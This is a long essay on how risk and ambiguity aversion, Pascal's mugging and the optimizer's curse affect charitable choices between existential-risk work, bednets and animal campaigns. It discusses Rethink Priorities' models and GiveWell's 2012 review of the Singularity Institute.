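| Project | Lowers risk | Raises risk | Basis points per $1 billion if it succeeds | Expected basis points per $1 billion | Healthy life-years per $1,000 |
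|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 9% | 0.5–5 | 0.15 | 13 |
| 2 | 11% | 9% | 1–10 | 0.3 | 47 |
| 3 | 49.5% | 40.5% | 0.5–5 | 0.8 | 88 |
| 4 | 81% | 9% | 0.5–5 | 1.6 | 188 |
| 5 | 49.5% | 40.5% | 1–10 | 1.5 | 200 |
| 6 | 81% | 9% | 1–10 | 3.2 | 374 |
| 7 | 81% | 9% | 5–15 | 7.2 | 844 |
| 8 | 49.5% | 40.5% | 5–15 | 3.5 | 422 |
| 9 | 11% | 9% | 50–150 | 6.9 | 806 |
| 10 | 81% | 9% | 50–150 | 72 | 8,525 |
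| 11 | 81% | 9% | 500–1,000 | 567 | 67,125 |
| 12 | 11% | 9% | 500–1,000 | 55 | 6,320 |

Nets provide 19.1 healthy life-years per $1,000. Project 1 is slightly worse, project 4 is about ten times better and project 7 is 44 times better. Duffy treats any difference smaller than tenfold as a tie because her estimates are so rough. A project becomes ten times better than nets at about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion, or roughly $670 million per basis point.

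Simple arithmetic nearly reproduces the last column. Eight billion people living for 150 years makes 1.2 trillion years of life, so one basis point is worth 120 million years. At $1 billion per basis point, each $1,000 buys 120 years. On that basis, existential-risk work is about 6 to 60 times as good as nets across the usual price range of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point. This comparison uses Duffy's figure for nets, which implies about $52 per healthy year. If nets cost $5,000 per life, a healthy year would cost about $135 and the advantage would be larger.

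Duffy calls projects 10 to 12 implausible because they reduce risk by far more than researchers usually expect. *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (Clatterbuck, 2024) reports that in surveys, these researchers typically estimate that an effective project reduces risk by 0.1 to 10 basis points per $1 billion. But not everyone would call the three projects implausible, since Jurkovic's prices of $3 million to $15 million per basis point amount to 67 to 333 basis points per $1 billion.

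Animal campaigns do better than most of the twelve projects if animals' experiences count for as much as Rethink Priorities estimates. On those estimates, campaigns against hen cages provide the equivalent of 1,132 years of healthy human life per $1,000, and only project 11 is ten times better. With much lower weights for hens, the figure falls to 73, still almost four times the figure for nets.

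### Four ways to be cautious

Rethink Priorities had published Duffy's risk models a few weeks earlier. Two of the four count only the catastrophes that a project actually averts or causes. A third also counts changes in the probability of catastrophe, and the fourth is based on the state of the world, regardless of the donor's contribution.

The first model, which Duffy devised with Hayley Clatterbuck, applies Buchak's risk-weighted formula to the difference a project makes. Causing a catastrophe ranks lowest, making no difference ranks in the middle and averting a catastrophe ranks highest. Causing a catastrophe gets extra weight because it ranks lowest.

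The second model, weighted linear utility, uses the size of each outcome instead of its rank. It multiplies each outcome's probability by a weight that grows with how bad the outcome is, then rescales the results so they add up to one. Causing a million deaths therefore gets more extra weight than causing ten, even if each is the worst possible outcome of its project. At the highest level of aversion Duffy tested, even the hen campaigns became worse than doing nothing, because they have a small chance of doing great harm.

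For the third model, Duffy draws many possible values for the uncertain inputs. Each draw gives a change in the probability of catastrophe, which she multiplies by the value at stake. She then averages the results, giving extra weight to the worst. A donor who uses this model worries that the project may raise the risk or leave it unchanged, but doesn't mind that, even if the project reduces the risk, it will probably make no difference to whether a catastrophe happens.

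The fourth model applies Buchak's formula to the whole world, which can be in one of eight states, depending on whether hens are suffering immensely, whether shrimp are, and whether an existential catastrophe has destroyed the value of the future. Because a project's effect on the probabilities of these states is uncertain, Duffy can also add ambiguity aversion.

### When a lower probability counts as a difference

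Duffy measures caution by asking how high the chance of saving 1,000 people must be before a donor prefers it to saving ten for certain. A risk-neutral donor needs a chance above 1%. Suppose a mildly cautious donor needs 3%. If her risk function has the form r(p) = pᵃ, her exponent a is about 1.31, compared with 1.5 for the cautious donor in Pettigrew's case.

Suppose also that a successful $100 million project removes 0.2 basis points of risk. A backfire adds 30% as much risk as a success removes for projects 3 and 4, and 40% as much for project 1. The table shows each project's value in basis points, leaving out the smaller catastrophes that Duffy also models.

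| Donor | Project 1 | Project 3 | Project 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 0.015 | 0.075 | 0.157 |
| Cautious, counts changes in probability | 0.002 | 0.050 | 0.145 |
| Cautious, counts only catastrophes averted or caused | −0.009 | −0.029 | −0.002 |

Project 4 has one chance in about 62,000 of averting the catastrophe and one in 1.9 million of causing it, so it is 30 times as likely to avert it as to cause it. But the cautious donor in the bottom row gives the chance of averting it only 3% of its normal weight, because that chance is so small, and gives the chance of causing it 131% of its normal weight. For her, the harm therefore outweighs the good, and she would rather do nothing.

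The donor in the middle row is equally cautious but looks at different numbers. She sees an 81% chance that the project lowers the risk, which she treats as 76%, so the project keeps 92% of its value. Project 1 loses nearly 90% of its value even for her, because it has only an 11% chance of lowering the risk.

The threshold for the bottom row can be very low. With these figures, project 3 is worse than nothing for a donor who needs a 1.6% chance of saving the 1,000, and project 4 is worse than nothing for a donor who needs a 2.8% chance.

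Duffy's own results show an equally wide gap. Her first report included a conservative project with a high chance of helping and effects that last 10,000 to 100,000 years. Its risk-neutral value was about 40,000 units per $1,000. It was worth about 25,000 to a donor with strong ambiguity aversion who counted changes in probability, but about −6,300 to a moderately cautious donor who counted only averted catastrophes. When the effects lasted only 100 to 1,000 years, the project's value to the moderately cautious donor was about −60. Longer-lasting effects don't make the project worthwhile for this donor, because they also increase the harm from any catastrophe she might cause.

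### What happened to the twelve projects

Duffy's results depend mostly on how reliable a project is.

| Kind of project | Counts only averted catastrophes | Counts changes in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable: 81% chance of lowering the risk, 9% of raising it | Better than nothing under small to moderate aversion | Keeps a high value |
| Unpredictable: 49.5% and 40.5% | Worse than nothing under slight aversion | Better than nothing, but not ten times better than nets |
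| Usually without effect: 11% and 9% | Worse than nothing under slight aversion | Loses value quickly and is usually worse than nothing under stronger aversion |

Even the reliable projects lose most of their lead if only averted catastrophes count. Even low aversion brings most of the plausible projects within a factor of ten of nets. If changes in probability count, projects 6 and 7 stay clearly ahead of nets even at the higher level of ambiguity aversion that Duffy tested.

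Projects 8 and 9 show why expected value is a poor guide for these donors. A risk-neutral donor values project 9 almost twice as much as project 8. But project 9 has an 80% chance of having no effect, so a donor with strong ambiguity aversion can consider it worse than doing nothing while still giving project 8 a positive value.

Difference-making aversion doesn't always favour global health either. In the first report, Duffy compared nets with a campaign for road-safety laws in developing countries. The campaign had about a 24% chance of success and about the same expected value as nets. Low to moderate aversion cut the campaign's value by at least half.

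In Duffy's second report, aversion to the worst states of the world made existential-risk projects more attractive relative to the alternatives, though bed nets and several animal campaigns remained competitive. Adding enough ambiguity aversion again made the projects with a low chance of helping worse than doing nothing.

Her first report suggests the opposite. Its risky project with effects lasting 100 to 1,000 years was about 80 times as good as nets for a risk-neutral donor but only ten times as good for someone moderately averse to the worst states. The two reports use different projects and time horizons, so their results needn't agree. Still, a donor who mainly fears the worst states can't assume that this fear strengthens the case for every existential-risk project. Duffy's eight states leave out futures worse than extinction, such as the miserable AI dictatorship that Clatterbuck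 mentions.

### Which way of counting is better

Almost any single grant against existential risk will seem futile to someone who counts only averted catastrophes, but a small gift to a malaria charity is also unlikely to save a life. At $5,000 per life saved, a $50 donation has about a 1% chance of saving anyone. Bednets look safe in Duffy's comparison partly because $100 million buys so many of them that the total number of lives saved is fairly predictable.

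Counting changes in probability avoids this problem, but it leaves out the worry that made many donors cautious. If Evie were certain that her $1,000 lowered the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion trillion, she would have made a difference by this standard. She could no longer prefer nets on the grounds that her donation would almost certainly change nothing.

It also makes her choice depend on how she describes her uncertainty. Suppose one project is certain to lower the risk by 0.1 basis points, while another has a 50% chance of lowering it by 0.2 basis points and otherwise does nothing. Each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting the catastrophe. A donor who counts only averted catastrophes is indifferent between them, but an ambiguity-averse donor who counts changes in probability prefers the first.

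But it is often unclear whether an uncertainty belongs to the project or to the catastrophe. Suppose nobody knows whether a safety technique will work on advanced AI. One donor might say that funding it has an uncertain effect on the risk of catastrophe. Another might average over the possibilities and say that it lowers that risk by a small, definite amount. These donors could disagree about whether the grant is risky even though they agree about every fact.

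Rethink Priorities mentions a compromise, under which a project also counts as making a difference if it is a necessary part of a set of projects that together avert a catastrophe. This would suit a donor who wants to contribute to a successful joint effort but doesn't need to have decided the outcome alone. Duffy left this compromise for later research because it is hard to model.

### Favourable assumptions and criticism

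Duffy lists several assumptions that favour the existential-risk projects. All twelve lower the risk in expectation, and all but the least reliable have a 90% chance of having some effect, which is high for $100 million. She also assumes that a backfire can be no larger than a success. If backfires were as large as successes, project 8's expected reduction would fall from 3.5 basis points per $1 billion to about 0.8, making it about 5 times as good as nets instead of 22 times.

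Other assumptions favour the alternatives. She assumes that nets and animal campaigns have little chance of doing harm, and that hen campaigns have become only 20% to 60% less cost-effective in recent years. The models leave out diminishing returns, side effects and the benefits of spreading money across causes. Because many of the inputs are guesses, the models are better evidence of how a donor's attitude to risk changes a ranking than of which charity is best.

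Jack Malde made a more basic objection in *Rethink's CURVE Sequence* (JKM, 2023). He argued that risk-averse theories can recommend plainly bad decisions and don't even prevent donors from chasing tiny chances of enormous benefits. He thinks expected value has the strongest justification but isn't certain of it, so he would score each option under every theory and average the scores, weighted by how likely each theory is to be correct. An enormous score for existential-risk work under the theory he finds most likely would dominate the average.

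Malde also wanted Rethink Priorities to study specific projects, and suggested looking for ones whose effects would be permanent, such as influencing who first builds human-level AI.

Clatterbuck gives examples of reliable and unreliable projects, which she warns are speculative. Better protective equipment and air filtration would predictably help in an ordinary pandemic and are unlikely to cause an extraordinary one. Hunting for dangerous viruses could help scientists prepare vaccines, but the information might help somebody start a pandemic. She considers AI governance and evaluations fairly safe, and a pause in AI development riskier because less responsible developers might get ahead. After working on these models, she became less sympathetic to difference-making aversion and more averse to ambiguity.

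### Real funds in 2026

Rethink Priorities launched two tools based on this research in May 2026. Its Cross-Cause Fund divides donations among funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks, and its Donor Compass suggests how donors could divide their own giving. The model behind both tools uses estimates for real funds instead of hypothetical projects, and it can also count benefits more than 500 years away.

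One of the Donor Compass model's risk settings is for donors who distrust the most optimistic estimates. It counts each fund's simulated outcomes in full up to the 97.5th percentile. Above that, the weight falls to 1% at the 99th percentile and zero at the 99.9th. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* uses data from March 2026 to give the scores for a donor who cares only about humans and counts benefits more than 500 years away at a tenth of their value.

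| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Score when distrusting the top outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear risk | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| AI safety | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

These results are more extreme than Duffy's. Under risk neutrality, the lead over global health grows from tens of times to more than 10²⁵ times, because these results include the far future. But a donor who distrusts the top 2.5% of outcomes would rather give nothing than give to any of the three catastrophic-risk funds.

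This setting heavily penalises a project that could do either great good or great harm. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of adding 100 units of value, a 1% chance of destroying 90 and a 98% chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is 0.1. If a donor ignores the best 2.5% of outcomes but keeps all of the worst, the value falls to about −0.9. A donor who also ignored the worst 2.5% would value the project at zero.

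Under Malde's method of averaging scores across theories, a donor who is 80% confident in the sceptical setting and 20% in risk neutrality should still fund biosecurity. But the AI safety fund's negative score in the sceptical setting is about 25 times as large as its positive score under risk neutrality, so even 4% confidence in the sceptical setting makes its average score negative. Contrary to what Malde expected, averaging therefore doesn't guarantee support for existential-risk work if one of the theories counts a possible backfire as an enormous loss.

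The Cross-Cause Fund combines 14 sets of values and beliefs. Five of them, with 30% of the total weight, place no value on anything more than 100 years away, according to Rethink Priorities. At launch, animal welfare received 46% of the money. The model also reduces the value of all work outside AI safety by 40%, in case AI makes that work useless. Raising this reduction to 90% would direct little more money to AI safety, partly because some of the 14 sets are too risk-averse for long shots. *Cross-Cause Fund our first distribution round* reports that the fund distributed more than $700,000 in its first round.

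Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, which describes a later version of the model, acknowledges that the 97.5th percentile is a judgement call and that another threshold would give different results. It also describes the division of total extinction risk between AI, biology and nuclear weapons as uncertain, and small changes to those shares can redirect a lot of money. One commenter on the launch worried that a research team with many animal-welfare advocates might unintentionally favour that cause. The organisation's chief executive replied that it had published its inputs so that critics could challenge specific choices.

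Another commenter objected that the model ignores ants and termites, which campaigns for hens affect by changing how much land farmers use to grow feed. Nobody knows whether these effects are good or bad, and they could be larger than the benefit to the hens. Duffy replied that she had no sound framework for modelling them. If these effects did count, a donor who strongly dislikes doing harm might have to reject the hen campaigns as well, just as St Jules's donor was afraid to act in case she caused a tornado.

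## Pascal's mugger and the exaggerating grant applicant

The figures in a donor's model often come from the people who want her money. If an applicant claims to have saved ten times as many people as he really has, the donor can usually check this. A claim about a tiny chance of an enormous benefit is much harder to check, and a donor who ranks grants by expected value may conclude that she should make the grant even though she hardly believes the claim. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging.

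### A mugger without a weapon

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) described a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of simulated people if refused. The name alludes to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth believing in God however unlikely he is to exist, though the mugger's argument relies only on finite numbers.

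*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) turned the idea into a dialogue between Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. Pascal has ten livres in his wallet. The mugger offers to bring back ten times as much tomorrow, and Pascal puts the chance that he will keep his word at one in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times as much. Pascal still refuses, because he thinks the mugger is much less likely to keep a promise that large, and any chance below one in 2,000 makes it a bad deal.

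The mugger now claims to have magic powers that can produce any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and would use them to keep any promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The ten livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal hands over his wallet because he expects to gain 100 happy days in exchange for one.

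### When a bigger promise is worth more

Suppose a donor's credence that a mugger will save N lives is c × N⁻ᵃ. Here c is her credence in a promise to save one life, and a measures how fast her trust falls as the promise grows. The expected number of lives saved is:

N × c × N⁻ᵃ = c × N¹⁻ᵃ

If a is below 1, the expected value grows without limit as the mugger names larger numbers, so he can always promise enough to make her pay. If a is above 1, larger promises are worth less in expectation. If a is exactly 1, the size of the promise makes no difference. The table shows the expected number of lives saved when c is one in 1,000.

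| Lives promised | a = 0 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 1 trillion | 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000000001 |

If mosquito nets save one life per $5,000 spent, five dollars' worth also saves 0.001 lives in expectation. Buying nets therefore saves as many expected lives as paying the mugger when a is 1, and saves more than paying him for his larger promises only when a is above 1.

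When bargaining over money, Pascal sensibly trusts the mugger less as the promise grows. But he then settles on one credence for every promise the mugger might make, which sets a to zero, and he loses his wallet as a result.

He could have kept *a* above 1, but in Yudkowsky's original puzzle, a standard way of assigning probabilities rules this out. That method halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it, and some gigantic numbers have very short descriptions. In computer scientist Donald Knuth's arrow notation, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes. The extra arrow barely lengthens the description, so the probability hardly falls while the number becomes vastly larger. Yudkowsky (2013) noted in *Pascal's Muggle* that Bostrom's numbers are too small to cause this trouble. Yudkowsky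 would put the chance that a random stranger has such powers below one in 10¹⁸.

Some readers of the 2007 post objected that paying the mugger might cause the deaths just as easily as prevent them. Another reader answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. With enough lives at stake, even a minute difference between the two probabilities would decide the matter. A few people accept that they should pay. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Pascal's mugging*, they can argue that the feeling of absurdity is unreliable because human brains cannot grasp such numbers.

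### Applicants who name the largest stakes

Donors do hear arguments structured like the mugger's, though without the claim to magical powers. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021), the mugger asks for a pint of beer and appeals only to plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday act will affect it.

The best-known figures come from a 2013 paper by Bostrom, which *Exceeding Expectations* quotes. He estimates that the future could contain the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives, and gives that estimate only a 1% chance of being correct. He concludes that lowering existential risk by even a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives.

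His inputs imply a larger figure. Multiplying 10⁵² by 0.01 and then by 10⁻²⁰ gives 10³⁰ lives, whereas a hundred billion times a billion is only 10²⁰. He therefore understated the result by a factor of ten billion, although both figures lead to the same decision.

Suppose a foundation accepts this reasoning and receives two applications for $1 million. The first describes a project with one chance in a million of preventing a pandemic that would kall all 8 billion people alive, so it saves 8,000 lives in expectation. The second has no real plan but claims one chance in 10⁴⁰ of saving 10⁵⁰ future lives, which comes to 10 billion. Even if the foundation divides the second figure by a million because the evidence is so poor, the second applicant still wins with 10,000 lives. He can overcome any fixed discount simply by adding zeros to the number of lives he claims he could save. Careful applicants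 then have to exaggerate too or lose their funding.

The first applicant can reasonably reply that preventing the pandemic would save the same 10⁵⁰ future lives. Once both applicants count the same future, the stakes cancel out and one chance in a million easily beats one in 10⁴⁰. Naming huge stakes therefore helps an applicant most against charities that don't affect the far future, or against rivals who haven't yet thought of a future as large as his.

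### The Singularity Institute in 2012

GiveWell faced a milder version of this problem when people repeatedly asked it to evaluate the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute was a small charity, co-founded by Yudkowsky, that worked on making advanced AI safe. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published in May 2012, Karnofsky explained why GiveWell would not recommend it. Some supporters had told him that, even if the institute's arguments were weak and its staff less capable than one would like, its goal was so important that a tiny chance of success justified a donation. He called this argument a form of Pascal's mugging.

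Most of his assessment was about more ordinary matters. He found few impressive endorsements and no clear measures the institute could use to judge its progress. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080.

He also thought its work was more likely to raise the risk than to lower it, if it had any effect. The institute hoped to build an extremely powerful AI agent with carefully chosen goals. Karnofsky put the chance of this ending badly at more than 90%. He thought AI that worked as a tool, giving people information instead of acting for them, would be much safer. If he was right, the enormous stakes were a reason not to donate.

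Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or had not yet been clearly answered by the institute. The institute later reported that it had won judgments against two former employees over the theft and had tightened its financial controls. It also argued that AI tools had hidden dangers and that people would have strong incentives to turn them into agents. It was at least partly right about the incentives, since AI companies now compete to sell agents. Karnofsky's complaints about the institute's management did not depend on who was right about AI tools.

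The institute's leaders did not defend the argument from tiny probabilities either. They thought their chance of having a large effect was not tiny. Yudkowsky later wrote that people alive at such an early and important time should expect to find medium-sized chances of affecting the future, and so do not need to bet on tiny ones.

One estimate from this period looks very optimistic now. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (Kaas, 2013) reports that Anna Salamon told an audience at the Singularity Summit, the institute's conference, that AI risk research saved about eight present lives per dollar. At that rate, lowering existential risk by a basis point would cost about $100,000. Linch Zhang's later range of $100 million to $1 billion is 1,000 to 10,000 times higher. Early donations may have achieved more because so few people worked on the problem, and Zhang's figures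 are guesses too, but it's hard to believe that returns fell that far in about a decade.

Karnofsky took the cause seriously. He had already written on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. In 2012 he suggested that donors committed to reducing existential risk could put their money in a fund until they found a better organisation. Open Philanthropy later funded the cause under his leadership.

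### Adjusting a claim for its uncertainty

Karnofsky had set out his general answer to the mugger a year earlier, in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He compares a restaurant that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars with one that has three reviews averaging five. Most people would trust the first rating more. The website BeerAdvocate adjusted for this by treating every beer as if it had ten extra reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's average. Under that rule, the first restaurant would score 4.70 and the second 3.97.

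A donor can treat grants in a similar way. She begins with a prior, a probability distribution for how much good an action does before she hears any claim about it. Karnofsky uses a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An applicant then claims that a grant is worth X, with a standard error of s. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. The donor averages the prior mean and the claim, weighting each by the inverse of its variance:

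Adjusted value = (0 × 1 + X × 1/s²) / (1 + 1/s²) = X / (1 + s²)

A claim of 10 has an adjusted value of 5 if its error is 1, but only 10/101, or about 0.1, if its error is 10. If the error is always as large as the claim, the adjusted value is just under 1/X. A claim of 100 is then worth about 0.01 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so an applicant who adds a zero makes the application less attractive. But a donor who instead assumes a fixed 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless still values it at 0.0001 × X, which the applicant can increase without limit by claiming more.

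The method depends on the error growing with the claim. If the error stayed at 10 while the claim rose to 1,000, the grant would be worth about 9.9. Assuming a proportional error is reasonable when someone has simply guessed a number, but less so when the estimate is based on careful measurement.

The normal prior also matters because it makes a true value near 10 about 10²² times less likely than one near 0. Kaas quotes Carl Shulman's objection that vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charities do in rich ones. Under a normal prior, a charity more than seven standard deviations above the median should turn up about once in hundreds of billions. A donor with this prior would therefore have had great difficulty believing how cheaply vaccination saves lives.

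A prior with heavier tails gives exceptional grants a higher probability. Suppose that 99 grants in 100 come from Karnofsky's distribution and the other comes from a much wider one, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. The table shows the expected value of a grant, given its claimed value, if the claim's error is as large as the claim.

| Claim | Value under the normal prior | Value under the heavier-tailed prior |
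|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

An applicant who inflates a claim of 10 to 100 now makes it worth almost four times as much, but inflating it further to 1,000 lowers its value. A donor can't tell when exaggeration stops helping the applicant unless she knows how common exceptional grants are.

In Kaas's example, the chance that $1 million saves at least X lives follows a power law, (10/X)^1.5. That chance is one in 1,000 for 1,000 lives and one in a million for 100,000 lives. Multiplying each number of lives by its chance gives 1 for the smaller claim and 0.1 for the larger. The applicant with the larger claim therefore needs roughly ten times as much evidence, which is demanding but quite ordinary. Kaas points out that people accept something with much longer odds against it when they recognise an acquaintance in a foreign country.

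Karnofsky thought the crucial question was whether the prior probability of having an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. It does exactly when *a* is above 1, and in Kaas's power law *a* is 1.5. A donor can therefore refuse the mugger and still fund an existential-risk charity that has good evidence. Karnofsky agreed, and said he objected to charities that relied on the size of the stakes instead of making a strong case that they could help.

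### The best-looking of a hundred grants

Estimates can mislead a foundation even if every applicant is honest. Suppose it considers 100 grants that would each save 100 lives. It estimates each one separately, with a standard error of 40 lives and no bias. The highest estimate will on average be about 2.5 standard errors too high, so the foundation will expect that grant to save about 200 lives. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse, and it gets worse with more options. With 1,000 grants to choose from, the overestimate rises to about 3.2 standard errors.

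The curse also biases the choice towards speculative grants. Suppose 50 of the 100 grants are well studied, with a standard error of 10 lives, and the other 50 are speculative, with a standard error of 100 lives. The best-looking well-studied grant will seem to save about 122 people, and the best-looking speculative one about 325. A foundation that takes these figures literally will nearly always choose a speculative grant, even though all 100 are equally good.

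Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that donors who rely on informal judgement have the same problem, since they pick whatever looks best from a set of uncertain options. The essay also questions whether a Bayesian adjustment fixes it. In principle, the adjustment removes the bias completely. A foundation that knew all its grants were equally good would adjust every estimate to 100 lives. But the foundation would have to know how much grants really differ, and for charities nobody has a figure like BeerAdvocate's site average.

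David Barry, commenting on GiveWell's post, showed how much a donor's expectations should depend on how widely charities vary in cost-effectiveness. He started from an estimate that treating parasitic worms saved a life for $100, and assumed that this figure came from the top 5% of such charities. A donor should then expect a typical one to save a life for about $260 if the middle 95% differed in cost-effectiveness by a factor of ten, and for about $4,500 if they differed by a factor of 10,000.

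### A penalty for claims of unique influence

The economist Robin Hanson proposed another reason to distrust the mugger, one that Yudkowsky calls a leverage penalty. If one person decides the fate of N others, nearly everybody in that situation is one of the N. So before looking at any evidence, a donor should put her chance of being the one who decides at about one in N. This sets a to 1, so the size of the promise no longer affects the calculation. The mugger can make his offer more attractive only by providing better evidence.

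Yudkowsky objects that this penalty can make a person impossible to convince. He imagines a mugger who offers to save a googolplex of lives (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). When the victim refuses, the mugger tears open the sky. The victim still has to refuse, because no human brain could take in enough evidence to overcome odds of one in a googolplex. A physicist who applied the same penalty would have to reject a simple, well-confirmed theory of dark energy if it implied that our descendants could number a googolplex.

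The penalty is less of a problem at the scale of the universe we can see. Yudkowsky considers a case in which the 100 billion humans who have ever lived could determine the fate of 10⁸⁰ lifetimes, and puts the prior probability of being in that position at around 10⁻⁶⁸. About 226 bits of evidence would overcome those odds, far fewer than the roughly one million bits that human eyes send the brain each second. He found the resulting attitude unsatisfactory but could see no better prior than one that penalises both leverage and complexity.

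If a foundation applies the penalty, applicants gain nothing by claiming larger stakes. The penalty doesn't help much in choosing between AI safety projects, because evidence that humanity is at an early and influential point in its history supports all of them equally. Each applicant still has to show that her own project would make a difference.

Another defence is to cap the value of any outcome. If nothing can be worth more than a trillion lives, Pascal's credence of one in 10 quadrillion makes any promise worth at most 0.0001 lives. However, the cap also limits the value of saving real lives.

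### What funders do instead

Coefficient Giving relies mainly on rules about what to fund and whom to trust. The table lists four of its safeguards, followed by one that Karnofsky recommended in 2011.

| Safeguard | Exaggeration it can catch | Exaggeration it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals and visible results | A project that nobody could ever call a failure | A project that meets its goals without lowering the risk |
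| A strong track record | A confident applicant who has achieved little | A successful applicant whose new project is much harder |
| Recorded forecasts | Grant investigators who are regularly too hopeful | Claims about chances of one in a million |
| Best and worst plausible cases | A plan that could do serious damage | A best case that is possible but extremely unlikely |
| Several independent lines of evidence | An estimate that depends on one weak argument | Estimates that share a hidden assumption |

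The benefit of independent evidence follows from the Bayesian formula. A claim of 10 with an error of 10 is worth about 0.1. Four independent estimates that agree on 10 halve the error, which raises the value to about 0.4. A hundred would cut the error to 1 and raise the value to 5. If the estimates all come from the same earlier guess, the error hardly shrinks.

These safeguards can be consistent with risk neutrality, because correcting an inflated estimate is different from avoiding a gamble. Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded the charity Giving What We Can, similarly argued in reply to Karnofsky that choosing the option with the highest expected value is separate from how one calculates that value. Karnofsky himself said that he was risk-neutral in his giving.

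A flat refusal to fund vague projects can also be risk-neutral. Some vague projects may have a high expected value, but a foundation that pays for grand promises will receive more of them, and its staff will have less time for good applications. A risk-neutral funder has to count those effects, so she may do more good by following a rule than by judging each case separately.

A funder who has made every correction to her estimates, and still always prefers the better-evidenced of two grants with the same expected value, is averse to risk or ambiguity. In practice, nobody writes down the whole adjustment, so even the funder may not know whether she is risk-neutral. In GiveWell's post, Karnofsky admits that he trusts his intuitions more than his formal argument, and would probably keep his objections if the argument turned out to be flawed. His intuitions may reflect long experience of disappointing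 charities, but they could also include some plain dislike of long shots.

### Large claims that are true

In the 1940s, a promise that agricultural research would save a billion people would have sounded as far-fetched as the mugger's, but the Green Revolution may have saved that many. A funder who always dismisses enormous claims won't be fooled by exaggerators but will also reject the few applicants who are right.

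Whether that is a good trade depends on how few they are. Suppose 1,000 applicants each ask for $1 million and claim they will save a million lives, but only one is right and the others would achieve nothing. Funding them all costs $1,000 per life saved, which is cheaper than nets at $5,000. But if only one applicant in 10,000 is right, funding them all costs $10,000 per life saved, and nets are better.

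The funder can usually do better by investigating first. Suppose she spends $20,000 investigating each application, which exposes nine-tenths of the false claims and never rejects the true one. With 1,000 applicants, the cost falls from $1,000 per life to about $120. With 10,000, it falls from $10,000 to about $1,200, so the large claims become worth pursuing. GiveWell's post warns that donors who act on rough estimates will see no reason to pay for sceptical inquiry into their favourite causes. But a risk-neutral donor who calculates properly has a strong reason to pay for it, because it stops her from wasting most of her money.

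It works only if the investigator can tell true claims from false ones. In AI safety, she can check an applicant's competence and accounts, but she can seldom check the claimed effect on existential risk.

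## A chain of bets at ever longer odds

A donor who has corrected for exaggerated claims and knows the true odds of a long shot still has to decide how small a chance of success is worth funding. Suppose a dying woman holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. She accepts. He then offers 100 years at 99.9% of that chance, then 1,000 years at 99.9% of the chance before, and so on. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, use this story to show that every way of ranking gambles has a consequence most people would reject.

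| Trades accepted | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 4,603 | 10⁴⁶⁰³ | 1% |
| 13,809 | 10¹³⁸⁰⁹ | just under 1 in a million |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and reduces her chance of getting it by a thousandth, so refusing any single trade looks foolish. But if she accepts all 50,000, she will almost certainly die that night.

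She has three options. She can accept every trade, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. She can refuse one of them however much the devil raises the prize, which they call timidity. Or she can hold that each ticket is better than the one before but that the last is not better than the first. This rejects transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

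If she gives up transitivity and also prefers the first ticket to the last, there is always another ticket she would rather have than the one she holds. If she would pay a little for each swap, the devil can lead her round the circle until she has no money left. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour giving up transitivity, though they think it fair for readers to take the option more seriously after seeing the problems with the others.

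### Accepting every trade

Recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism, the view that for any sure good and any probability above zero, however small, there is a finite prize so large that a chance of it at that probability is better. Wilkinson accepts this view in *In defence of fanaticism*. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets and certainly save one life, or fund speculative research into running minds on positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, the research could lead to infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson thinks funding the research is better even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

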